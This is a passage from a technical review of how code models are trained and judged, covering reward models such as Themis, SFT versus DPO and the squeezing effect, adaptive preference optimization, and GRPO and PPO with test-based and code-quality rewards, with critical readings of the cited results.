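Many earlier models scored close to 50%, the rate of random guessing, on every criterion except correctness. Athene, a general-purpose reward model and one of the best earlier models, was right on about three-quarters of the readability and security pairs. The smallest Themis model has less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters but beat it on all four criteria other than correctness.

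Training a model only on correctness was a poor way to teach it to judge other properties of code. Paul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the correctness pairs alone, and it scored 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on speed, 62.3% on readability and 75.6% on security.

Training on all five criteria gave better results on each one than training on that criterion alone. Readability gained the most, rising from 71.1% to 86.1%.

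Training on one language also improved results on others, especially similar ones. After training on 50,000 Python pairs, a model scored 83.4% on JavaScript but only 69.8% on C++. Training on the same number of Java pairs gave 79.6% on C++, and a mixture of all eight languages gave 83.6%.

### High accuracy on similar data

The training commits and test commits come from different projects and different years, so the model can't have done well just by memorising the training commits. But the same pipeline produced both sets, with the same kind of filtering by language models, and the later version of the file is always the preferred one. A model could do well by recognising what later versions tend to look like. This might also explain part of the benefit of training on several criteria, since the commit pairs for every criterion share that pattern.

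The readability results suggest that this problem is real. The test contains 1,371 commit pairs from the pipeline and 128 pairs from NoFunEval, an older benchmark of maintainability fixes verified by CodeQL. Themis-RM-32B scored 90.2% on the commit pairs and 59.4% on NoFunEval. With only 128 pairs, 59.4% is just above what guessing could plausibly produce. The 0.6B model scored higher on NoFunEval, at 65.6%, so the larger model's advantage disappeared outside the pipeline.

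A low score on NoFunEval doesn't prove that Themis-RM is bad at judging readability, because removing a CodeQL warning doesn't always make code easier to read. The label on a commit doesn't prove that the change improved readability either. It shows that a project merged the change and that language models classified it as an improvement, but nobody asked readers which version they understood better.

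The results for speed are more convincing. Themis's 32B model was right on 86.3% of 212 pairs from EvalPerf, which wasn't a source of its training data. The pairs are based on measured performance, so the model was predicting a fact about the programs without running them.

Security falls in between. Themis's 32B model scored 96.0% on 173 security pairs from CodePrefBench, which also come from outside the pipeline. But the secure program in every pair is a repair by GPT-4o, and Themis's training data include 37,690 machine-written repairs, so the model may have learned to recognise the style of a repair as well as the vulnerability.

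Discarding changes on which the language models disagreed probably made the test easier too. Accuracy on the remaining commits is weak evidence of how well a model judges changes that improve one property and harm another, where a developer might most want advice.

### Choosing among many programs

In practice, a judge often has to find a good program among many candidates, some of them almost correct. Venkatkrishna and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy at comparing pairs of programs only weakly predicts how useful it will be. This accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the judge's scores are, how well it handles almost correct programs, or how it performs on programs unlike its training data.

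Paul and colleagues found that two general-purpose reward models with almost the same accuracy on correctness pairs differed widely when ranking larger sets of solutions. On the pairs, Athene-RM-70B scored 87.7% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 87.3%. In the ranking test, the models received 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems and were scored on how well they brought fully correct solutions into the top ten. Depending on the language, Skywork scored between 90% and 91%, and Athene between 25% and 29%.

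Themis-RM-32B did best, at 97% to 99%. Its ranking was less reliable further down the list, and its scores correlated with the true order at only 0.50 to 0.54. CodeScaler-8B, trained on correctness alone, matched the Themis model of the same size in this test, so the extra criteria gave no clear advantage on contest problems.

A reward model's success at picking the best program doesn't capture everything important about it. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that read the full record of a coding agent's attempt at a task. The model answers YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded, and the relative probability of YES is the score. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%.

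The two versions of the judge differed in how well they separated successes from failures across all attempts, and in calibration, which is how closely a score matches the real chance of success. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. One version's calibration error was three times the other's, and training collapsed when Shum and colleagues used the less calibrated version as a reward in reinforcement learning.

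Code may also happen to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Venkatkrishna and colleagues built a test for this from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. They altered the incorrect programs in ways known to bias language-model judges toward them, and the correct programs in ways known to bias judges against them. Paul and colleagues found that Themis-RM-32B still chose correctly in 81% to 83% of cases, while most of the other models they tried scored below 66%. Themis-RM-0.6B scored between 50% and 53%, down from 77.0% on the ordinary correctness pairs.

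## Fine-tuning on chosen answers and on preference pairs

Preference pairs can also train the code-writing model directly, without a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the chosen program in each pair, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both programs. Yin and colleagues argue that the choice between them should depend on whether the property has a checkable best solution.

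### The two losses

A language model writes a program token by token, so the probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes program y for task x, and let y⁺ be the chosen program. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

where E is the average over the training pairs. If the model gives a chosen program a probability of 0.3, the loss for that pair is 1.20. It reaches 0 only if the probability reaches 1. The rejected program plays no part.

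DPO is a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn a high reward r while staying close to a reference model, π_ref. The reference is normally the same model as it was after SFT, and a constant β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, set out the derivation. For the model π that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty,

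$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

The term C depends only on the task. The Bradley-Terry model from the previous section uses only the difference between two scores, so C cancels when both programs answer the same task. With y⁻ as the rejected program, the reward model's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

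Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered a program's probability. Both are 0 at the start, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss then falls as the gap between them grows, and it makes no difference whether the chosen program becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. The required gap is enormous. With β at 0.1, the loss gets down to 0.01 only when the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of about 10^20. (This is possible because a program's probability is a product of many factors.)

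### Zero loss with a less likely chosen answer

Yin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that has only three possible answers. The data contain one comparison, in which y₁ is chosen and y₂ is rejected, so y₃ has not been compared with anything.

| Model | y₁ (chosen) | y₂ (rejected) | y₃ | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
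| One optimum for DPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |
| The optimum for SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the DPO loss is zero although the chosen answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. Any model that sometimes gives y₁ and never gives y₂ has a DPO loss of zero, including the model that SFT would produce. Yin and colleagues prove more generally that driving the SFT loss to zero forces the chosen answer's probability to 1, while driving the DPO loss to zero only forces the rejected answer's probability to 0.

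Xu and colleagues had published a nearly identical example in 2024, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 before training and 0.1, 0 and 0.9 afterwards. They used it to warn that DPO can favour answers nobody has evaluated, with unpredictable results. Yin and colleagues think the same behaviour could let the model find a better answer than the chosen one.

The example shows an outcome that the loss permits, but training won't necessarily produce it. Suppose the model stored a separate score for each of the three answers. Every training step would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ and leave y₃ alone, so the probability of the chosen answer could only rise and would never fall to 0.2. In a real model, the chosen answer can lose probability because all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that changes the score of one answer also affects the others.

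### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A training step that makes one token less likely lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

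Here is one such step for four possible tokens, with a step size of 1 and D as the rejected token:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| D (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A gains 0.11 although D loses only 0.04, because B and C also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger if the rejected token was already unlikely.

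DPO also raises the chosen program's probability, which can offset the squeeze. But once the chosen and rejected programs diverge, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel neatly.

Ren and Sutherland measured the effect on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using general assistant data rather than code. During DPO, chosen answers, rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen during SFT.

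Yin and colleagues repeated the measurement on three small code models, using 2,500 training pairs and tracking the probabilities of several programs on 500 tasks. DPO lowered the probability of every program they tracked, even when SFT came first. In the efficiency experiment, the tracked programs included some that were faster than the chosen one. The probability shifted to the outputs that were already most likely under the model.

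*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes this shift as harmless if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" more likely. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other answers, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

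Razin and colleagues found that the chosen answer loses more probability when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. That could be a particular problem for code, where a correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single line. In their experiments, leaving out the pairs with the most similar answers worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Other remedies change the training itself. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. After four passes of DPO, their model's answers beat those of a model trained the standard way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeeze to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the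 loss curves most sharply, and reduces it with a training method that penalises sharp curvature.

### From the theorem to a hypothesis

Yin and colleagues derive a two-part hypothesis from this behaviour:

- If a property has a verifiable optimum, SFT is sufficient. DPO adds little and may do harm, because it moves probability away from a program that is already optimal.
- If it has none, SFT followed by DPO works best. SFT brings the model up to the level of the chosen programs, and DPO lets it explore better ones.

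The theorem does not involve verifiability, so its consequences are the same for correctness and speed. In both cases, they depend on the quality of y₃.

If the property is correctness and y₃ is a second correct program, the DPO optimum in the table always gives a correct program, as SFT does. If y₃ is wrong, the share of correct answers drops from 30% to 20%. If the property is speed, DPO helps when y₃ is faster than the chosen program but makes the code worse in 80% of answers when y₃ is slower.

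A task usually has many correct programs, as the four duplicate checkers show, and moving probability from one to another does not make the output less likely to be correct. Yin and colleagues, however, treat any drop in the probability of y₁ as harmful when they discuss correctness. SFT has the opposite drawback of lowering the probability of correct programs that are not in the data.

The hypothesis is partly right. If the chosen program has no faults, DPO can at best match it on that task, whereas a faster or shorter program than the chosen one may exist. But DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no step that searches for one, because the model doesn't write new programs during training and nobody measures the ones that become more likely. The chosen programs would also be hard to beat, since each was the best of about 27 correct solutions on average.

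A model can also have more to learn after SFT on programs that can't be improved. The best model in the experiment below solved 27% of new problems after this training, so comparing right and wrong programs might still have taught it something useful.

### The experiment on six properties

Yin and colleagues set aside 500 of the 5,000 problems in the test portion of APPS for evaluation. For the other 4,500, they used the solutions supplied with APPS and new ones from three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters, each of which wrote ten solutions per problem. This gave 120,833 solutions that passed all tests. They then built a set of pairs for each property.

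| Property | Pairs | Chosen program | Rejected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3,868 | Highest test score | Lowest test score |
| Security | 3,145 | Without the inserted vulnerability | With it |
| Smells | 9,077 | No Pylint warnings | A particular warning |
| Efficiency | 3,358 | Fewest instructions | Most instructions |
| Complexity | 3,392 | Lowest Radon score | Highest Radon score |
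| Conciseness | 3,349 | Fewest tokens | Most tokens |

The test scores come from a method similar to one in *CodeDPO* (2024), which ranks programs and tests together. Let P be a table with a 1 wherever a solution passes a test and a 0 elsewhere, and let F be the same table with the ones and zeros exchanged. All solution scores s and test scores t start at 1, and five rounds of updates follow:

$$s \leftarrow \alpha P t + (1-\alpha)\,s \qquad\quad t \leftarrow \alpha F^{\top} s + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

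Here α is a constant between 0 and 1. A solution's score rises when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring solutions fail it. This gives extra weight to hard tests, but also to faulty tests that good solutions fail.

Yin and colleagues state in their 2025 preprint that they removed every solution that failed a test. This would have left no incorrect programs to serve as the rejected answers in the correctness pairs, and the published version corrects the statement.

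They trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters for up to five passes through each set of pairs, using SFT, DPO, or SFT then DPO. Each model then wrote five programs for each of the 500 test problems. They scored the results with {Preference}@k, the adapted form of pass@k from the first section. With five programs and k set to 5, a problem scores 1 if at least one program passes all tests and also meets the standard for the property, and 0 otherwise. Each problem contributes up to 0.2 percentage points to the overall score.

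The measure has a different name for each property, such as Clean@5 for smells and Simple@5 for complexity. A second measure, the rate, is the share of passing programs that meet the standard. Security has only a rate, which comes from a separate benchmark, CyberSecEval.

A model can beat the solution supplied with APPS just by matching the quality of its training examples, so the scores for efficiency, complexity and conciseness don't show whether DPO led the model to write better programs than the chosen ones.

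### What DPO added after SFT

The table compares SFT alone with SFT then DPO. The averages and the counts of models come from the published scores.

| Measure | SFT then DPO higher | SFT alone higher | Average change from adding DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, Pass@5 | 0 models | 5 models | −1.0 |
| Security rate | 3 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Smells, Clean@5 | 0 | 6 | −0.9 |
| Smells, clean rate | 1 | 5 | −1.2 |
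| Efficiency, Efficient@5 | 4 | 2 | −0.3 |
| Efficiency rate | 5 | 1 | +2.6 |
| Complexity, Simple@5 | 1 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Simplicity rate | 3 | 2 | +0.3 |
| Conciseness, Concise@5 | 4 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Conciseness rate | 6 | 0 | +3.4 |

For correctness and smells, the results go in the predicted direction, but the differences are small. Yin and colleagues highlight Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which fell from 27.0% to 25.8% on correctness when DPO followed SFT, or from 135 problems to 129. If the two versions disagreed on only 36 problems, the version with SFT alone would have won 21 to 15. A coin tossed 36 times gives a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. The paper reports a single score for each model and method, with no margin of error.

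The security results are evenly divided. DPO after SFT helped most with CWE-328, the use of weak hash functions, where the share of secure answers across the six models rose from 91.2% to 94.2%.

The conciseness results are the strongest evidence for using DPO after SFT. All six models had a higher conciseness rate with both stages than with SFT alone. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B had the largest gain, from 86.8% to 97.2%. The other gains were between 0.9 and 3.3 points, which is small given that each trained model produced only about 145 passing programs on average. The efficiency rate also rose for five of the six models.

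A rate can rise because a model no longer solves the harder problems. Yin and colleagues checked for this by comparing one solution from each version of a model on the problems that all versions had solved. The version trained with SFT and then DPO most often gave the best solution for efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

The Simple@5 results contradict the hypothesis, since SFT alone did better in five of the six models. Yin and colleagues attribute this to DPO lowering the share of programs that work. That is plausible, but it means that SFT alone is the better choice for anyone who wants simple code that also works.

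The complexity results would fit the hypothesis better if complexity were in the other group, but complexity has a recognisable minimum. Judging by their average score, most of the chosen programs were already at or near that minimum. This suggests a simpler rule than Yin and colleagues' own, which is that DPO may help when the chosen programs leave room for improvement, whether or not anyone could recognise the best program. But this explanation was formed after seeing the results, and it rests on one property, for which all the results are doubtful because of how Radon probably treats scripts.

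Another result from Yin and colleagues is harder to reconcile with either rule. They built new pairs for efficiency, complexity and conciseness from programs at the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the best and worst. The chosen programs left more room for improvement, but the results of SFT followed by DPO fell by 3.1% on average. The researchers suggest the smaller gap between the programs in each pair made exploration harder.

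For all six properties, SFT supplied most of the improvement. These are the rates for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, in per cent:

| Property | Original | DPO alone | SFT alone | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 70.2 | 71.9 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| Smells | 82.1 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Efficiency | 80.8 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Complexity | 30.0 | 63.2 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Conciseness | 43.3 | 49.7 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

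The gains on code smells may be weak evidence of better quality in general. Kadam re-tested ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. Fine-tuning clearly beat the simple alternative of generating several programs and keeping the one a ranker preferred, but only on the number of issues that the techniques' own analysers reported.

### Adaptive Preference Optimization

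Yin and colleagues also propose a method that makes it unnecessary to decide which kind of property is involved. Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO) combines the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the T tokens of a program, presumably the chosen one. It is unrelated to the α in the test scores. If a program had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, α would be about 0.71. α is meant to start low, so that training begins as SFT, and to rise as the model learns the chosen programs, which gives DPO more weight.

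But the starting value may not be low, because most tokens in a program are easy for a code model to predict. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a 100-token program is 0.6, the probability of the whole program is only about 10^−22, but DPO already has more than half of the weight.

APO also doesn't adapt to the kind of property. Since α measures only how well the model has learned the chosen program, training shifts towards DPO for smells and correctness just as it does for speed. Under the hypothesis, this shift is a mistake for properties with a verifiable optimum, and the results support that. APO scored below SFT on Clean@5 for all six models. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it scored 20.0% against SFT's 23.6%, a difference of 18 problems. On correctness, it scored lower than SFT for four models and tied for two. These results don't fit the paper's summary that APO consistently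 matches or surpasses the existing strategies. APO did have a higher clean rate than SFT for five of the six models, meaning that a larger share of its working programs had no warnings, even though it solved fewer problems cleanly.

APO beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO on efficiency and conciseness in most models. On complexity, Yin and colleagues compare APO only with SFT followed by DPO, which APO beat on Simple@5 in four models. SFT alone did better than APO in four models and tied with it in one.

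Three of the six Efficient@5 scores for APO are impossible under the stated method. With 500 problems and five programs each, every score must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the paper gives 3.1%, 6.9% and 21.9%. The paper also uses the 21.9% score as its example of APO's advantage. The scores may come from a different number of samples or from a copying error.

APO is faster than training in two stages. On the correctness pairs, it took 219 minutes, compared with 344 for SFT followed by DPO. SFT alone took 122 minutes and needed about a quarter less GPU memory.

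### Better pairs and narrower corrections

DPO's weak results in this experiment may be partly due to the source of the pairs. The programs came from people and from larger models, so the models in training probably assigned many of them low probability. Ren and Sutherland expect the squeezing effect to be strongest under those conditions. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared pairs sampled from the model being trained with pairs from another model. The model's own samples gave better results on all eight scores reported, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* also finds an advantage for methods that sample from the current model and lower the probability of some of its answers.

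But DPO doesn't always do better than SFT, even when it uses the model's own programs. Xu and colleagues compared the two on APPS, using Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. For DPO, they used programs that the model had written and tests had labelled, and added a supplied solution when none of the model's programs worked. SFT alone did better at all three sizes and all three levels of difficulty. On the harder CodeContests problems, DPO with pairs from the dataset reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments.

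This supports the view that DPO does little to improve correctness, but not the view that SFT is sufficient. In the same study, reinforcement learning with test results as the reward raised the largest model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 44.4%.

Ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of every token in a rejected program, including the correct parts. For example, the faulty `check_adjacent` might be rejected in favour of `check_sorted`. Apart from the name, the only line of `check_adjacent` that isn't in `check_sorted` is the comparison of neighbouring elements. DPO still lowers the probability of the loop and both `return` statements, which a correct program also needs.

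*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) restricts the penalty to the lines that differ. A model writes a program and tests for it, then repairs the program for up to five rounds until the tests pass. The first attempt passed in 36.7% of cases, and repairs raised this to 67.5%. The final version becomes the chosen program, and a randomly selected earlier version becomes the rejected one. An algorithm finds the lines of the rejected program that don't appear in the chosen one. The loss ignores the rest of the rejected program but includes every token of the chosen program. Filtering left 59,302 pairs.

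The table gives the average scores of two models on nine measures of correctness, in per cent.

| Training | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | CodeQwen1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 45.5 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| DPO plus an SFT term | 43.6 | 46.0 |
| DPO on the differing lines | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| DPO on the differing lines plus an SFT term | 49.9 | 52.3 |

Ordinary DPO didn't improve either model, and adding an SFT term with a fixed weight made the results worse. Restricting the penalty raised both models' averages by more than 3 points over the released versions. Correctness has a checkable optimum whichever loss is used, so checkability can't explain these differences. The main comparison doesn't include SFT alone on the same chosen programs, so it doesn't show whether restricting the penalty works better than SFT. The team later renamed the method Target-DPO and published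 it in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025).

Other researchers have applied DPO to code without dividing the properties as Yin and colleagues do. *CodeDPO* uses it to improve both correctness and efficiency, with programs and tests that the model generates itself. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses DPO first to improve correctness and then online reinforcement learning to improve speed, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO alone raised the study's two average scores by 6.4 and 5.6 points, and the full sequence raised them by 7.8 and 10.2.

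## Reinforcement learning with measured rewards

SFT and DPO, as described so far, train a model on programs that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs during training, and each one is given a reward. An execution reward is one that comes from running the program, usually against tests.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method of this kind. A training step goes like this:

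1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. Tests or other tools give each program a reward.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. An update makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If the group has G programs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of program i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

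where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four duplicate checkers, and the reward is the share of ten tests that each one passes. Five of the test lists contain duplicates, but only two of those have equal values next to each other.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check_set` | 10 | 1.0 | +0.94 |
| `check_sorted` | 10 | 1.0 | +0.94 |
| `check_adjacent` | 7 | 0.7 | −0.47 |
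| Always returns `False` | 5 | 0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. `check_adjacent` passes most of the tests, but it becomes less likely because its score is below the group's mean. In a group with a mean below that score, the same program would have become more likely.

Every token in a program gets that program's advantage. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give the quantity that training then increases. Each token contributes

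$$\min\big(c\,\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(c,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

The trainer averages this over the tokens of each program, then over the programs in the group and over many tasks, and subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ratio c is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the program. The clip function keeps c between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token in a good program is 1.28 times as likely as it was, raising its probability further brings no gain, so one lucky sample can't change the model too much.

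If all the programs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This is common in programming languages with little training data. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) explains that an untrained model's programs in such a language mostly contain syntax errors, so none of them passes a test. SFT first teaches the model to write code that compiles, and then some programs pass more tests than others. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) instead gives partial credit, so a program that runs but prints nothing scores differently from one that doesn't run.

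The same thing happens when every program in the group passes every test. Training on correctness alone therefore stops on tasks where the model reliably reaches the checkable optimum. A reward for speed continues to favour some programs over others, because their instruction counts nearly always differ.

### How this differs from fixed pairs

Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, GRPO measures every program it reinforces. If the model writes a program better than any in the training data, that program gets the highest reward in its group. The programs with low rewards are ones the model currently tends to write, which should weaken the squeezing effect.

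The disadvantage of reinforcement learning is that it takes more computation, since the model has to write many programs and something has to score them. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which used school mathematics, training a model with 0.5 billion parameters took 0.07 GPU-hours with SFT or DPO and 6.1 with a reinforcement-learning method. The extra computation didn't help that model, which gained 14.4 points with SFT or DPO and 12.9 with reinforcement learning.

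### Whether SFT is enough for correctness

Yin and colleagues compared SFT only with methods that use fixed pairs, so their experiment couldn't fully test whether it is sufficient for correctness.

Xu and colleagues had already compared SFT with reinforcement learning in 2024. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict the expected reward, where GRPO uses the group average. A program earned 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. These are the shares of APPS problems that Code Llama solved in five attempts, in per cent:

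| Model size | Introductory: SFT | PPO | Interview: SFT | PPO | Competition: SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 29.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 36.4 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 44.4 | 10.1 | 18.0 | 3.9 | 9.1 |

SFT was slightly better than PPO for the smallest model, but PPO's advantage grew with model size. On the harder CodeContests problems, PPO raised the largest model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%.

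These results depended heavily on the set-up. The team's first version of PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems with the 34B model, less than half of what SFT achieved. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. When reinforcement learning fails, the cause may therefore be the settings more than the method.

Later studies started from much stronger models. Liu, Yang and colleagues (*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, 2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a large set of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then applied GRPO, with 8 or 16 answers to each of 128 problems per update. The model's score rose from 48.8% to 57.2% on one version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and from 43.8% to 52.1% on another.

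Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone produced more than half of that gain, reaching 53.5% and 48.0% without any rewards for programs. On EvalPlus, an easier benchmark, the score rose less, from 83.4% to 84.8%, which suggests that reinforcement learning matters most for problems the model can't yet solve reliably. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that training enabled the model to solve problems it previously couldn't.

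*Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of open models that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. These are the scores of the versions that reason before answering, in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| 7B, HumanEvalPlus | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| 7B, MBPP+ | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
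| 32B, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| 32B, HumanEvalPlus | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| 32B, MBPP+ | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

SFT clearly wasn't sufficient on LiveCodeBench, but most of the later gain came from DPO, which should add little if the hypothesis is right. Repeated runs of this benchmark typically differ by only about 0.3 points, so gains of 6 to 7 points are too large to be chance. Reinforcement learning added little to the coding scores, though it may have relied on DPO, since the team found that it brought greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. Tripling the number of reinforcement-learning steps for the 32B model improved its mathematics but left LiveCodeBench at 83.3%.

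*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* compares all three approaches on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Mercury, a set of LeetCode problems, the model solved 77.2% before training, 83.2% after SFT, 85.5% after DPO, 87.5% after GRPO and 89.9% after RLOO, a related method. The comparison is a little unfair to SFT, which trained on the fastest correct program for each problem rather than on programs chosen only for correctness.

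In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the older OLMo 2 models and found that reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage over SFT for code than for mathematics. They attribute this to rewards that match the coding task less well. Model size also matters, though small models can still benefit. In *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026), GRPO raised the HumanEval+ score of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model from 54.5% at step 10 to 70.2% at step 190.

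Results on related tasks agree with the Olmo results. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models on logical reasoning that a solver can check, and DPO beat SFT on the same data for every model family. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 of the same problems at least once, while 25 were solved only with DPO and 8 only with SFT, so DPO mainly made the model succeed more consistently. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained judges of code and got better results from GRPO than from DPO or fine-tuning on filtered answers.

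SFT is therefore not generally enough to ensure correctness. Having a checkable best solution may be a reason to use reinforcement learning, because training can then use tests to reward any correct program the model writes, including ones that look nothing like the example. How much reinforcement learning adds depends on the starting model, the difficulty of the problems and the quality of the tests.

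### Rewarding quality

Robeyns and Aitchison added code quality to the reward. Their library combines Pylint, Radon, the security analyser Bandit and other tools. Each reported issue has a weight that depends on its severity, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to W, the quality score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

A program with no issues scores 1, one low-severity issue (weight 1) lowers the score to 0.5, and one critical issue lowers it to 0.09. The full reward is a weighted sum of correct formatting, the share of tests passed, and quality:

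$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because ordinary puzzles give few opportunities for bad error handling or careless treatment of passwords. They compared each model with one trained without the quality reward.

| Model | Quality, without | Quality, with | Correctness, without | Correctness, with |
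|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality improved for all three models. The paper concludes that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's fell by 29%.

A higher score from the same analysers that supplied the reward is weak evidence of better code, so the researchers also had expert annotators compare pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models. The annotators saw the solutions in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the one of higher quality. They preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

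This is better evidence than a metric alone could give, and it involves a real choice between programs, unlike the labels in Yin and colleagues' training data. But it doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because the preferred model also wrote correct code more often, and annotators may have noticed. In a published example, its solution has type hints and no unused import, both of which are easy to see. The annotators' preference doesn't show whether such code is easier to maintain a year later.

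### Rewarding speed

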